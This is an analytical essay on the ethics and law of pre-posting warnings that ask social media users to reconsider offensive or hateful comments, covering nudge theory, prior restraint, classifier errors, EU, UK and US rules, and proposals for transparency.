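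Privacy is a more serious obstacle. Raters can't judge a cancelled draft unless the platform keeps it, and keeping drafts that people decided not to post could make them more guarded. The platform should ask for consent, store only a small random sample and delete it after labelling. People who agree may be less worried about surveillance than those who refuse, so even this trial could underestimate how much a warning inhibits the most cautious users.

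## Is it acceptable to steer what people say before they say it?

A warning is easiest to defend when the commenter can still post with one click and without penalty. A company that blocks the comment, or threatens to penalize the commenter's account for posting it, restricts speech and needs the same kind of justification as it would for removing the comment. Even a mild warning can raise moral objections, because the company is using software to judge what people say before anyone else has read it.

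### The argument from milder means

The usual case for warnings has four steps:

1. Hateful comments harm the people they attack.
2. Removal usually comes after people have read the comment, and it silences the author completely.
3. A warning comes before the harm and leaves the author free to post.
4. A platform that can reduce harm in several ways should choose the one that restricts speech least.

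Platforms should try a warning before they remove anything, partly because hate speech does harm and removal is unreliable. Both of these claims are fairly secure. *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025) describes psychological harm to victims and encouragement of hate crimes offline as key concerns about hate speech. Most of the hateful tweets that Tonneau and colleagues checked stayed online.

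Some of the systems that platforms and campaigners call nudges don't leave the speaker fully free to decide. ADL's *Posting Content and Comments* recommends letting users edit a flagged comment or "post it anyway, accepting the outcome". But it also suggests a delay "as a penalty" before another attempt, and automatic suspension for people who repeatedly ignore the nudges and try to trick the system. Someone who knows that ignoring warnings can lead to suspension is less free to ignore the first one, and a hard block leaves no choice. Such measures may be right for threats of violence, but a platform can't defend them on the grounds that the speaker decides.

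Calling a warning milder than removal also assumes that the platform would otherwise remove the comment. Twitter aimed its warning at language that its rules allowed, so most of the replies that triggered it would otherwise have appeared without interference, and the warning added a restriction, however small. An essay in Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, accuses supporters of soft paternalism of framing policy debates in ways that favour intervention, and points out that people tend to avoid extreme options. A warning looks more moderate when it is compared with removal than when it is compared with leaving the comment alone.

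The essay also argues that the risk of a slippery slope should count against an intervention. Meta took a small step in that direction when it extended Instagram's sterner warning to first attempts.

When a platform permits a comment, warning its author can be justified only by the benefit to recipients and the small burden on the author. That benefit was modest in Twitter's trial.

### Does a warning bypass people's judgement?

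The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch make a well-known objection to nudges in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), which Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018) quotes at length. They distinguish freedom, meaning the options a person has, from autonomy, "the extent to which they have control over their own evaluations and deliberation". A nudge leaves the options open but may push someone towards one of them by means other than rational persuasion.

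Hausman and Welch imagine a government that gets people to brush their teeth by flashing a subliminal message during television programmes. Viewers could still refuse, but the message would influence them without engaging their judgement. Hausman and Welch think this might threaten liberty, broadly understood, more than punishing drivers who don't wear seat belts.

A pre-posting warning is very different, because users can see it and disagree with it. Hausman and Welch also accept cooling-off periods, which counteract bad decision-making without pushing people towards a particular choice. A message that only asked users to take a moment before posting would be one. A message that calls the comment offensive does push users towards changing it, so it is acceptable only if it counts as rational persuasion. It can if it is true and gives the user a reason to reconsider, such as the comment's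 likely effect on the recipient.

A mistaken warning gives the user a false reason to change their comment. Hausman and Welch list false information alongside force and threats as ways of replacing someone's judgement with another person's. The platform knows that some of its warnings are wrong, even though it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. It could tell users that software flagged the comment and that the software makes mistakes.

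In *The Power of Nudges, for Good and Bad*, Richard Thaler, the economist who wrote *Nudge* with Cass Sunstein, proposes three rules for acceptable nudging. A nudge should be transparent and never misleading. People should be able to refuse it easily, preferably with one click. There should also be good reason to believe that the behaviour it encourages will make the people being nudged better off.

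Twitter's warning was easy to refuse, and most users did refuse it. It was only partly transparent, because users could see the warning but not the threshold that triggered it. The rule about welfare is harder to apply, because a warning is mainly meant to protect the comment's recipient rather than its author. Sunstein (2024) recognises nudges that reduce harm to others, such as fuel economy labels that mention environmental effects. A platform can rely on this justification without showing that authors benefit, but it has to show that the comments it flags harm somebody, which it can't do when the software has flagged a compliment.

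The layout of a warning's buttons can steer people too. Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, describe an iPhone setting that let people turn location tracking on with one tap, but made them get past a warning and tap red text to confirm before turning it off. A comment warning with a large green "Delete" button and a faint "Post anyway" link would steer people in a similar way. Commenters could still post, but the design would rely on their inattention instead of reflection.

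Even an open appeal to reason can be manipulative. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that nudging can be compatible with reasoning, but that designers can then rely on people to guide themselves towards the designers' ends. Suppose a platform lowers its threshold for showing warnings because advertisers dislike heated political arguments. Users who sincerely reconsidered their comments would believe they were sparing someone's feelings, when they would be helping the company sell advertising.

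### Which version of the author should decide?

The argument from regret relies on the assumption that the calm author knows better than the angry one. Hausman, one of the two objectors, questions this kind of assumption in a later paper, *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022). He describes Mary, a borderline diabetic who takes two helpings of chocolate mousse at a party and regrets it the next morning. He argues that people often form their preferences when they have to choose, so despite her regret, Mary may have had no hidden "true" preference for a nudge to reveal.

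The same doubt applies to comments. Someone who calls a politician a liar at midnight and regrets it in the morning may have become wiser or only more cautious, and software can't determine which.

Hausman still defends some nudges, arguing that some rules of thumb about good choices hold for most people. For example, displaying healthy food prominently in a cafeteria will benefit many customers and do little harm to the rest. "Don't send an insult while you're angry" is a similar rule, and it supports asking people to wait before posting. It gives a platform much less reason to suggest what they should think once they have calmed down.

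Showing warnings only to users who consent would avoid most of these problems. *DeMod* (2024) presents a tool that people can run on their own posts before publishing. It explains what it detects and offers personalised changes. The classifier may make the same mistakes as a platform's, but users have chosen to have their posts checked. However, people who enjoy insulting strangers are unlikely to use such a tool. A platform could instead turn warnings on for everyone and let users switch them off, which would at least spare people who had found the warnings useless or insulting.

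### Is it a form of prior restraint?

Emma Llansó's *No Amount of "AI" in Content Moderation Will Solve Filtering's Prior-Restraint Problem* (2020) compares automated filtering before publication with prior restraint, the control of speech before it appears. The classic example is a censor who has to approve a book before a printer can publish it.

Whatever the law provides, censorship before publication can be considered morally worse than a penalty afterwards. The public never sees what the censor stopped, so it can't dispute the decision. The censor also has to act on predicted harm rather than harm that has occurred. Everyone has to submit their work for inspection, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong.

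A warning that the author can dismiss avoids the central problem of requiring permission to post. But the platform still inspects every comment that could trigger the warning. If the warning leads an author to cancel a legitimate comment, readers can't know that they missed it. When a platform wrongly removes a published comment, some readers may have seen it and can complain.

A forced delay is harder to classify. In *Putting the brakes on online hate*, the Dutch columnist ten Houten (2026) proposes that software on the user's device hold threatening messages for 30 to 60 minutes and then ask for a second confirmation. He argues that this delays speech without censoring it, and that anyone who still wants to see a mayor hanged after 45 minutes is a deliberate extremist.

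Holding a message is reasonable if it contains a real threat, but the software could also hold a message from someone who quotes a threat they have just received and asks for help. Frischmann and Benesch cite the similar objection that speed bumps slow ambulances as well as reckless drivers. During a live debate or an emergency, a comment that appears an hour late may be useless, so for its author the delay has the same effect as a block.

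### Whose anger counts as the problem?

Critics object that civility norms treat wronged people's anger as the problem, instead of whatever made them angry. Suppose a man comments under a news article, "With respect, Muslims can never truly belong in this country." A Muslim woman replies, "You're a racist coward." Software that detects rudeness may let his comment through and ask her to reconsider hers.

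The warning on her reply wouldn't be a classifier error, because she did insult him. But other readers could see from her anger how serious his remark was, and they might not have seen that from a calm correction. A rule based only on tone favors people who can attack others politely, often because the subject doesn't affect them personally.

*A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024) describes workshops in which four groups of stakeholders imagined a phone keyboard that detected toxic messages. The researchers concluded that some users might misuse such a system to validate their attacks. For example, a user whose comment drew no warning could point out that the platform had no problem with it.

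Defenders of warnings can reply that the woman is still free to post her answer, and that the warning doesn't tell her she was wrong to be angry. Other Muslim readers may also prefer a discussion without a long exchange of insults. These are good replies if the warning is worded neutrally, but they don't justify interrupting her and not him.

A platform could stop showing warnings on replies to comments that its software rates as hateful. This would help only if the software detected polite hate speech, which it often misses. Exempting replies to insults in general would be a bad idea, because in a long quarrel each person is answering the other's insults. A better option might be a warning that acknowledges the possible provocation, for example by offering users the chance to report the original comment as well as edit their reply.

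### Can a warning be neutral?

Frischmann and Benesch defend many kinds of friction by comparing them with limits on the time, place or manner of speech. A ban on megaphones in the middle of the night, for example, applies whatever the speaker wants to say. Their online equivalent is WhatsApp's limit on forwarding. Once a message had been forwarded many times, users could pass it on to only one person or group at a time, whatever it contained. WhatsApp reported that the spread of such messages fell by 70%.

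A classifier-based warning isn't content-neutral, because whether users see it depends on what they wrote. Frischmann and Benesch acknowledge in a footnote that a law requiring TikTok's warnings on sensitive videos wouldn't count as content-neutral, since those warnings depend on a judgement about the content. The same reasoning would apply to a law requiring Twitter's reply warning.

A defender might answer that rudeness is part of the manner of speech, like volume. "Taxes are too high, you idiot" and "Taxes are too low, you idiot" should both trigger a warning, so the warning favours neither opinion. This is a fair defence of the aim, but unlike a sound meter, a classifier has to process the words, so its scores can depend on the subject. Older systems, for example, penalised sentences for containing the word "gay".

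A platform can't defend hate speech warnings as neutral rules about tone, because definitions of hate speech refer to what a comment says about a group. A platform that warns people against dehumanising immigrants is judging their opinion as well as their tone. It may be right to do so, but it has to argue that such comments harm people.

Frischmann and Benesch also explore delaying messages according to how well the sender and recipient know each other, regardless of the wording. Messages between close contacts would arrive immediately, those between acquaintances seconds later, and those between strangers minutes later. They admit that the idea might seem outlandish and don't present it as a finished proposal. It would slow abuse from strangers, but it would delay a stranger's thanks or a voter's question to a candidate for just as long.

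### Three designs compared

The strength of the objections depends on whether the platform briefly pauses every reply, shows a dismissible warning on flagged replies, or blocks a reply until the user changes the text.

| | Pause on every reply | Warning on flagged replies | Block until the text changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the author post the original? | Yes, after a few seconds | Yes, with one click | No |
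| Does the wording determine who is interrupted? | No | Yes | Yes |
| How does it influence the author? | Gives time to think | Gives a reason to reconsider | Refuses the comment |
| What does a classifier's mistake cost a legitimate author? | Nothing, as there is no classifier | An interruption and a false accusation | Their own wording, or the whole comment |

A neutral pause, applied to every reply, has the fewest moral problems but affects far more people than warnings do. In Twitter's trial, users in the control group each sent about 199 replies in six weeks, and the classifier rated about 193 of them as not offensive. The pause would have interrupted all 193. If 5% of flagged replies were harmless, the warning system flagged only about 0.1 harmless replies per user, so the pause would interrupt roughly 2,000 times as many harmless replies.

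A pause before every reply would be less unpleasant each time than a warning, because nobody would be accused of writing something offensive. If each pause lasted five seconds, the average user in the trial would have spent about 17 minutes waiting over the six weeks. Frischmann and Benesch recognise that people may learn to ignore alerts that appear on every post, and suggest showing them at random. Pausing only one reply in 20 would reduce the waiting to less than a minute, but 95% of the offensive replies would then be posted without a pause.

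The warning on flagged replies is a reasonable compromise if it states that the flag may be wrong, is easy to dismiss and carries no penalty. It is still open to the civility objection, and a site that uses it should check whose comments the warning interrupts.

Blocking a post before publication is acceptable for enforcing some formal rules. A Reddit forum that refuses titles without a question mark doesn't prevent anybody from expressing an opinion. Blocking comments that software classifies as hateful is a prior restraint in the full sense, and it can make people publish words they wouldn't have chosen. It should be limited to comments that the platform would be justified in deleting, such as direct threats, and the classifier should be at least as accurate as one used for deletion.

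### Companies, communities and governments

The same warning can be more or less acceptable depending on who requires it. *Content Under Pressure* (2022) traces the American suspicion of laws that single out particular content to a fear of an official government view of what people should think. Private individuals and organisations, by contrast, routinely take people's opinions into account in their relationships. A gardening forum that asks members to rephrase insults is acting as a private host might at a dinner party.

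A community's rule is the easiest to justify, especially if members helped write it and can find another forum when they disagree. ChangeMyView's users, for example, have joined a forum that exists for good-faith debate. A large social network has weaker grounds for assuming that its users agree to its rules. They may have joined to keep in touch with relatives, and they can't leave without losing those contacts.

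Frischmann and Benesch criticise companies for choosing interventions in private, without public oversight or published research on the effects. A company that wants users to accept its warnings could publish the threshold for showing them, the classifier's error rates for different groups and the results of its trials.

Comment warnings raise more serious concerns when a government is involved. Hausman and Welch think that a representative government should be reluctant to influence citizens by anything other than rational persuasion, because organised efforts to shape their choices are disrespectful. Schmidt's *Power to Nudge* describes the further worry that nudges are too inconspicuous for citizens to properly control how the government uses them. Users can easily see a comment warning, but not the threshold at which the classifier triggers it. A government that could adjust that threshold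 could discourage criticism of a policy without banning any of it.

Thaler thinks people overstate the difference between nudges by governments and nudges by companies. A dominant platform can influence more conversations than many governments can, but a government can impose one rule on every platform at once, which leaves dissatisfied users with nowhere else to go.

Government pressure can also influence a company's decision to show warnings. *Automation in Moderation* (Bloch-Wehba, 2020) examines efforts by lawmakers in Europe and elsewhere to encourage platforms to stop unlawful content automatically before anyone sees it. If a platform introduces a warning mainly to satisfy a government, its users have the same reasons to object as if the government had ordered it. Content-neutral friction, such as a pause on every reply, is less dangerous because a government can't easily use it to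 target an opinion.

### What the public accepts

Surveys on hate speech suggest that many people would accept measures stronger than a warning. In early 2019, Munzert and colleagues asked 1,390 people in Germany and 1,232 in the United States to act as moderators. Each person judged eight invented social media posts and could choose sanctions including deletion, an account ban, dismissal from work, a fine or prison.

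American participants judged the post "Women are just different from men" very or extremely hateful in only 2% of their ratings, and German participants in 5%. For "Women should be killed", the figures were 83% and 87%. People in both countries generally preferred either to take no action or to delete the post. Permanent bans, job loss and prison had no broad support, even for extreme hate speech.

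This preference for acting on the message instead of punishing its author fits a warning without penalties better than one that threatens action against an account. But Munzert and colleagues didn't offer a pre-posting warning as an option. People who want a platform to delete a call for murder may not be satisfied if it only asks the author to reconsider.

In a more recent survey with similar results, *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post that called for a group to be punished and described its members as "filthy animals". Of these people, 72.4% wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend the account, 21.1% preferred a warning label or reduced visibility, and 6.9% wanted the platform to do nothing. Support for removal or suspension was comparatively low in the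 United States. The warning label would appear to readers on a published post, so support for it doesn't indicate what people think of a private message to the author.

Both surveys concerned hateful posts, whereas most pre-posting warnings respond to ordinary insults. People may be much less willing to let software interrupt ordinary insults. Respondents' answers may also depend on what they have just read, because Munzert and colleagues found that seeing the hateful posts reduced support for an internet free of censorship.

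Participants in that study also tended to favour their own political camp when they judged posts. Majority support for a warning system would therefore be weak evidence that it treats unpopular speakers fairly. People who use reclaimed slurs or reply angrily to racists are a small part of any national sample, and most other respondents who support the system would rarely see its mistaken warnings.

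## Who is accountable when a warning is wrong?

Usually no one is accountable to the user when a warning is wrong. If a platform removes a comment, European Union law entitles the user to an explanation and often an appeal. If the user drops the comment after a mistaken warning, the same law probably provides neither, because the platform didn't restrict anything. The UK's regulator recommends warnings but doesn't require them, and the US Constitution probably protects a platform's freedom to show them. These laws mostly deal with illegal content or breaches of a platform's rules, while many warnings concern rudeness that breaks neither the law nor the rules.

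### One mistaken warning

Suppose Leila, a nurse, replies to a news story about abuse in hospitals: "A patient told me he didn't want a filthy Muslim touching him. I treated him anyway." The software flags the patient's words and shows a warning that her reply may be hateful. She worries about her account and cancels the reply.

If the platform had published Leila's reply and then removed it, there would be a dated post, a decision and probably a notice. After the warning, she may not have a copy of what she wrote. *An end to shadow banning* (Leerssen, 2023) examines sanctions that the people affected can't detect. In this case, Leila knows about the warning, but nobody else can tell that a reply is missing.

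She has five options, none of them very good:

1. **Post the reply anyway.** This solves her immediate problem if the warning carries no penalty, but it doesn't correct the software.
2. **Tell the platform.** She needs somewhere to do so. On OpenWeb's sites, some people used the edit box, and Simon quotes one who replaced a flagged comment with "What is offensive about the truth and what I said?"
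3. **Complain to a regulator.** Every EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator that accepts complaints about breaches of the EU's platform rules. A single honest mistake by a classifier is unlikely to be a breach.
4. **Go to court.** She would have to show that the platform broke a contract or a law, and it is hard to put a value on a reply that nobody read.
5. **Ask for her data.** In the EU or the UK, she can request the draft and its score. This is her best chance of obtaining a record, but only if the platform kept one.

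### Which EU rules apply

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on how platforms handle what users post. It defines content moderation as activities, automated or not, aimed in particular at "detecting, identifying and addressing" illegal content or content that breaks the platform's terms (Council of the European Union, 2022).

A warning that enforces a rule against hate speech plausibly fits this definition. Twitter's warning fits less well, because it targeted language that Twitter allowed. The content must also be "provided by recipients of the service". Leila arguably provided her reply when she pressed the button, but someone whose phone checks a half-typed sentence probably hasn't provided anything yet.

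The table gives the most plausible reading of each article for a warning that enforces the platform's rules.

| Article | What it requires | Dismissible warning | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Describe moderation tools in the terms of service | Probably applies | Applies |
| 15 | Report on moderation every year, including automated tools' error rates | Probably applies | Applies |
| 17 | Give the author a statement of reasons | Probably doesn't apply | Probably applies |
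| 20 | Let the author complain, free of charge, for six months | Probably doesn't apply | Probably applies |
| 21 | Let the author take the dispute to an outside body | Probably doesn't apply | Probably applies |
| 25 | Avoid deceptive or manipulative design | Applies | Applies |

Article 15 is the most useful of these for warnings, because the reports it requires must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools. They must also specify the tools' precise purposes, which is a good reason to report warnings separately from removals. But the requirements don't cover thresholds, error rates for different groups or the number of people who cancelled a comment. Since July 2025, platforms have had to collect their figures using a common EU template.

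Articles 17 and 20 apply only if the platform has restricted something. A warning that Leila can dismiss with one click doesn't restrict the visibility of her reply, and if she cancels the reply, the decision is formally hers. A block is different, because the platform refuses the reply and nobody can see it. Article 17 applies regardless of how a platform imposes a restriction. Otherwise a company could avoid the article by checking comments just before publication instead of just after. A platform would therefore have a weak argument if it claimed that it can't restrict a comment it never published.

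Some designs fall between the two. A 30-minute delay is probably a restriction, because Article 17 requires the platform to state how long a restriction lasts, where relevant. A platform that lets users ignore a warning but shows the comment to fewer people has also restricted it, since the article lists demotion as a restriction.

If the platform had blocked Leila's reply, it would have had to tell her which rule she had supposedly broken and whether software was involved, and send its reasons, without her personal data, to a public database. Qualified staff would have had to supervise the answer to any complaint. She could then have gone to a certified dispute body, although it can't impose a binding settlement. A warning that persuades her to cancel also keeps the reply from appearing, but it triggers none of these duties, which gives companies a reason to prefer warnings.

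The Act exempts most small companies from the annual reports and the complaint system. A newspaper's comment section may also be exempt from the rules for online platforms if it is a minor part of the newspaper's service. The Act's definition of moderation covers activities "undertaken by providers", so it may not cover volunteers who write their own rules, as Reddit's moderators do.

Article 25 can apply even without a restriction, so it could cover a warning that hides the "Post anyway" link or invents a penalty. An honest mistake is harder to call deceptive. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it considered the design of X's blue check marks deceptive. The Commission doesn't appear to have ruled on a pre-posting warning.

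Even a right to appeal may not give users a chance to defend themselves. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeals didn't let users explain themselves or submit evidence. Someone in Leila's position would need to do that to show that she was quoting somebody else.

### Ofcom recommends prompts but doesn't require them

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, published guidance on the safety of women and girls in November 2025. According to Ofcom's *Tech firms must up their game to tackle online harms* (2025), companies "should consider" prompts that ask users to think again before posting harmful content. An earlier Ofcom announcement gave as examples nudity, depictions of illegal gendered abuse and detected misogyny, which overlaps with hate speech.

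The Online Safety Act 2023 required Ofcom to produce guidance on protecting women and girls online (Ofcom, 2025). Companies don't have to follow it, and SCL's *Ofcom issues final guidance on protecting women and girls online* describes it as a voluntary code without statutory force. The law firm Wiggin summarises the guidance's approach as a combination of persuasion, reduction and removal, and gives prompts as an example of persuasion.

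Companies will still be under some pressure, because Ofcom plans to report on their individual progress in summer 2027 and may recommend changes to the law if they do too little. Its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, called this transparency "a very strong incentive" in the BBC's *Ofcom vows to name and shame platforms over online sexism*. The charity Refuge welcomes the prompts in *What does Ofcom's VAWG guidance mean for women and girls*, but calls for a legally enforceable code.

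The Free Speech Union, a British campaign group, objected to the draft guidance because it expected companies to restrict speech the law doesn't require them to restrict. It also argued that semi-coerced moderation tends to remove more than necessary. The objection is weaker for a prompt that users can dismiss than for removal, but a company that wants a good report in 2027 has more reason to introduce prompts than to check their accuracy. Ofcom's announcement doesn't ask companies to publish how often their prompts are wrong.

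In its February 2025 draft guidance, Ofcom recognised that over-zealous enforcement can lead platforms to remove survivors' posts about sexual violence by mistake. It suggested that companies could set up an external ombudsman for appeals. A warning triggered by descriptions of abuse could discourage the same survivors from posting.

UK law may give Leila a clearer right to complain than EU law does. Section 21 of the Online Safety Act requires platforms to accept complaints from users they have "given a warning" because of their content. This applies only if the platform considered the content illegal or, on a service that children are likely to use, harmful to children. The Act classes abuse that targets someone's religion or race as harmful to children, so a hate speech warning might qualify, though a warning about ordinary rudeness probably wouldn't.

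Under this wording, a platform could argue that saying a comment "may be hateful" isn't concluding that it is, or that the section concerns formal warnings to account holders. Leila could also complain that the platform was neglecting its separate duties on free expression and privacy. Section 21 allows this complaint whether or not she received a warning.

### Platforms' rights in the United States

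In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Texas and Florida that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. It returned both cases to the lower courts, which hadn't examined everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that when a platform selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed, the First Amendment protects those choices as expression. A state can't override them merely because it wants a different balance of opinions.

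A warning should be an easier case, because the platform is delivering its own message. A state that banned warnings on comments about immigration, for example, would probably violate the platform's First Amendment rights. The amendment restrains governments, so it gives Leila no claim against a private company that misjudged her.

In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice if it lets an AI tool decide what is hateful and remove it. The same question could arise about warnings if a company told a language model to flag "hate" without defining the word.

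A law that required platforms to warn people about hateful drafts would force companies to deliver a message they might disagree with, and the message would depend on what the user had written. Courts usually uphold such laws only if the government has a compelling reason and no less restrictive means would work. Twitter's 6% reduction in offensive replies would be weak evidence that a law met this test. Courts are more lenient about requirements to disclose uncontroversial facts, but whether a comment is hateful is often disputed.

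In November 2025, a federal judge in Colorado temporarily blocked a state law requiring platforms to show young users messages about social media's effects on health. Those messages didn't depend on what users wrote, so a mandatory warning about hateful comments could be even harder to defend.

U.S. states may not be able to force companies to publish much about their warnings. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. California agreed in February 2025 not to enforce those parts. American users may therefore have to rely on voluntary disclosure, or on figures that companies publish to comply with European law.

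### When an ignored warning becomes evidence

A platform can record that a user ignored a warning that looked like advice, and use that record later. Simon writes that "repeatedly ignoring nudges and trying to trick the system" justifies stronger measures, such as automatic suspension. Simon lists both conditions, so OpenWeb wasn't proposing to suspend people merely for dismissing warnings. OpenWeb also lets publishers suspend users who try several times to post a rejected comment. Simon says data from the warning test helped the company detect trolls faster.

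Someone who puts spaces between the letters of a slur after seeing a warning has shown that they understood the objection. Simply dismissing the warning is much weaker evidence of this. Users in Twitter's trial sent 69% of flagged replies unchanged, and people whose comments are harmless have the best reason to do so.

An automatic rule can also turn a modest difference in errors into a large difference in punishment. Suppose that a site suspends anyone who dismisses five warnings, and that two people each post 200 harmless comments. The software wrongly flags 1% of the first person's comments and 3% of the second person's, perhaps because the second often quotes abuse. Both dismiss every mistaken warning. If the errors are independent, the chance of suspension is

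P(at least 5 errors in 200) ≈ 5% at an error rate of 1%, and 72% at 3%

The second person receives three times as many mistaken warnings on average, but is about 14 times as likely to be suspended.

Platforms could avoid this by counting a dismissal against a user only after a person has confirmed that the comment broke a rule. They should also tell users in the warning whether dismissing it has consequences. Ofcom's announcement lists prompts alongside "timeouts" for users who repeatedly attempt abuse, so companies that adopt both will have to decide whether dismissing prompts counts toward a timeout.

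EU law gives users much stronger rights once a platform suspends them. The platform must give its reasons and the facts it relied on, which should include any ignored warnings, and larger platforms must also accept a complaint. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning and a case-by-case assessment. That assessment must consider how much of the person's content was illegal, how serious it was and, where possible, what they intended. A count of dismissed prompts about rude comments wouldn't meet this standard. A company could still suspend people for breaking its own terms, so Leila might have no effective right to challenge her warnings until she had already lost her account because of them.

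### Data protection and stored drafts

OpenWeb's analysts compared comments before and after editing, so the company must have kept at least some of the original drafts. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which still applies alongside the Digital Services Act, a draft linked to an account is personal data even if the user never posts it.

Under the GDPR, the platform needs a legal basis for storing the draft, has to tell users why it stores it, and can't keep it longer than that purpose requires. If it collected the draft to show a warning, it can't freely reuse it to profile trolls or target advertising. Users can ask for a copy and, in many circumstances, for deletion. The UK has similar rules.

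Some drafts need extra protection because they reveal a person's religion, political opinions or sexuality. Leila's reply, for example, suggests that she is Muslim. The GDPR makes an exception for sensitive information that a person has clearly made public, which could cover a published comment but not one she cancelled. Software that reads drafts on the user's device may also need the user's consent under separate EU rules on electronic privacy, unless the reading is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested.

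The GDPR also restricts decisions made entirely by software if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A warning that Leila can dismiss is probably too minor to qualify. An automatic suspension could qualify, especially if the user earns a living through the account. In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about credit checks, that people affected by such decisions are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A suspended user could argue that the explanation must include how the platform counted ignored warnings.

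Deleting cancelled drafts immediately protects privacy but destroys the evidence that a warning was wrong. As a compromise, a platform could delete the text and keep only the classifier's score, the threshold and what the user did. The platform could then calculate how often people cancel, but to find out how many cancelled comments were harmless, it would have to read a sample of drafts with the users' consent.

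### A minimum that outsiders could check

An individual appeal would do little for Leila, since she could have posted the reply anyway. She would benefit more if the platform had to find and correct mistakes that affect many people. It could start by publishing five things:

| What to publish | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|
| The threshold, and the dates when it or the classifier changed | Whether a change in warnings came from users or from the software |
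| Precision, based on human ratings of a random sample | How often warnings are right |
| False positive rates for different groups | Whose legitimate comments the software interrupts most |
| The share of harmless flagged comments that authors cancel | How much legitimate speech the warnings suppress |
| A comparison with randomly chosen users who see no warnings | Whether the warnings reduce abuse |

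Precision should be measured against the wording of the warning. If the warning calls a comment hateful, raters should judge whether the comment is hateful, because a high score for detecting rudeness does not justify that warning.

The first measurements would take fairly little work. If three people each reviewed the same 1,000 flagged comments at 30 seconds per comment, they would spend a combined 25 hours. For a classifier with 95% precision, the estimate of its precision would be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

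Measuring false positives by group takes more organisation but not much more reading. Suppose 500 volunteers from a minority group each allow the platform to check 200 of their comments. The software scores all 100,000, and raters read only the ones it flags. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the comments, the raters will find about 100 mistakes, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20% of its true value. The uncertainty would be larger in practice, because a few volunteers might account for many of the mistakes.

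Each warning should also give a reason by naming the rule and highlighting the words that seem to break it. Some classifiers make this difficult. Chance and Chang point out that WildGuard doesn't identify the category of harm behind its decisions. OpenAI's moderation tool returns scores for named categories, but not the threshold for acting on a score. Chance and Chang argue that a transparent policy determines whether anyone can correct a system's failures.

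Transparency about the policy doesn't guarantee that an explanation reflects how the model made its decision. In one audit, giving models explicit definitions changed their explanations more than their decisions. A platform should therefore test its explanations, for instance by removing the highlighted words and checking whether the score falls.

Users should also have a "this is wrong" button that posts the comment immediately and records the objection. Using it must be optional, so that people who dismiss a warning without objecting aren't treated as admitting guilt. People who cancel should also be able to report the mistake without posting their comment. The platform could review a random sample of the objections. The number of clicks wouldn't measure the error rate, because some abusive users would press the button every time and many wrongly warned people never would.

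Outsiders need enough access to verify the company's figures. The Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and lets approved researchers request data to study systemic risks. Detailed rules for those requests took effect in October 2025. Auditors could ask raters to label a fresh sample of flagged comments and compare the results with the company's own.

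### Objections to disclosure

Small publishers have a serious objection, which is that they lack the resources for thorough testing. A local newspaper might spare 25 hours to check its warnings, but it won't have 500 volunteers from each minority group or enough comments for a useful randomised trial. Its software supplier could test the classifier across many sites and publish the results. Those results might not apply to the newspaper's own readers, so the newspaper should still check a small sample of its flagged comments.

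Companies also worry that disclosure helps people evade the classifier. Knowing the exact threshold helps little if the classifier is private, because users can't see their scores. Anyone can already test a live warning by changing a word and resubmitting the comment, which is why OpenWeb allowed only one warning per comment. Highlighting words helps evaders more than disclosing the threshold does. But users gain little by avoiding a warning they can dismiss without penalty. Evasion matters much more if the same classifier also blocks comments or contributes to suspensions. In that case, the platform could give the commenter a reason and share the technical details only with auditors.

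Companies that disclose more could also face more criticism. Critics can examine the flaws in Twitter's trial because Twitter published it in detail, while TikTok has published no comparable study of its prompt. If a disclosure rule applied only to warnings, a company could avoid it by dropping them and quietly showing flagged comments to fewer people. Regulators could prevent this by requiring the same error figures for every automated measure that affects users' comments, including removal and demotion.
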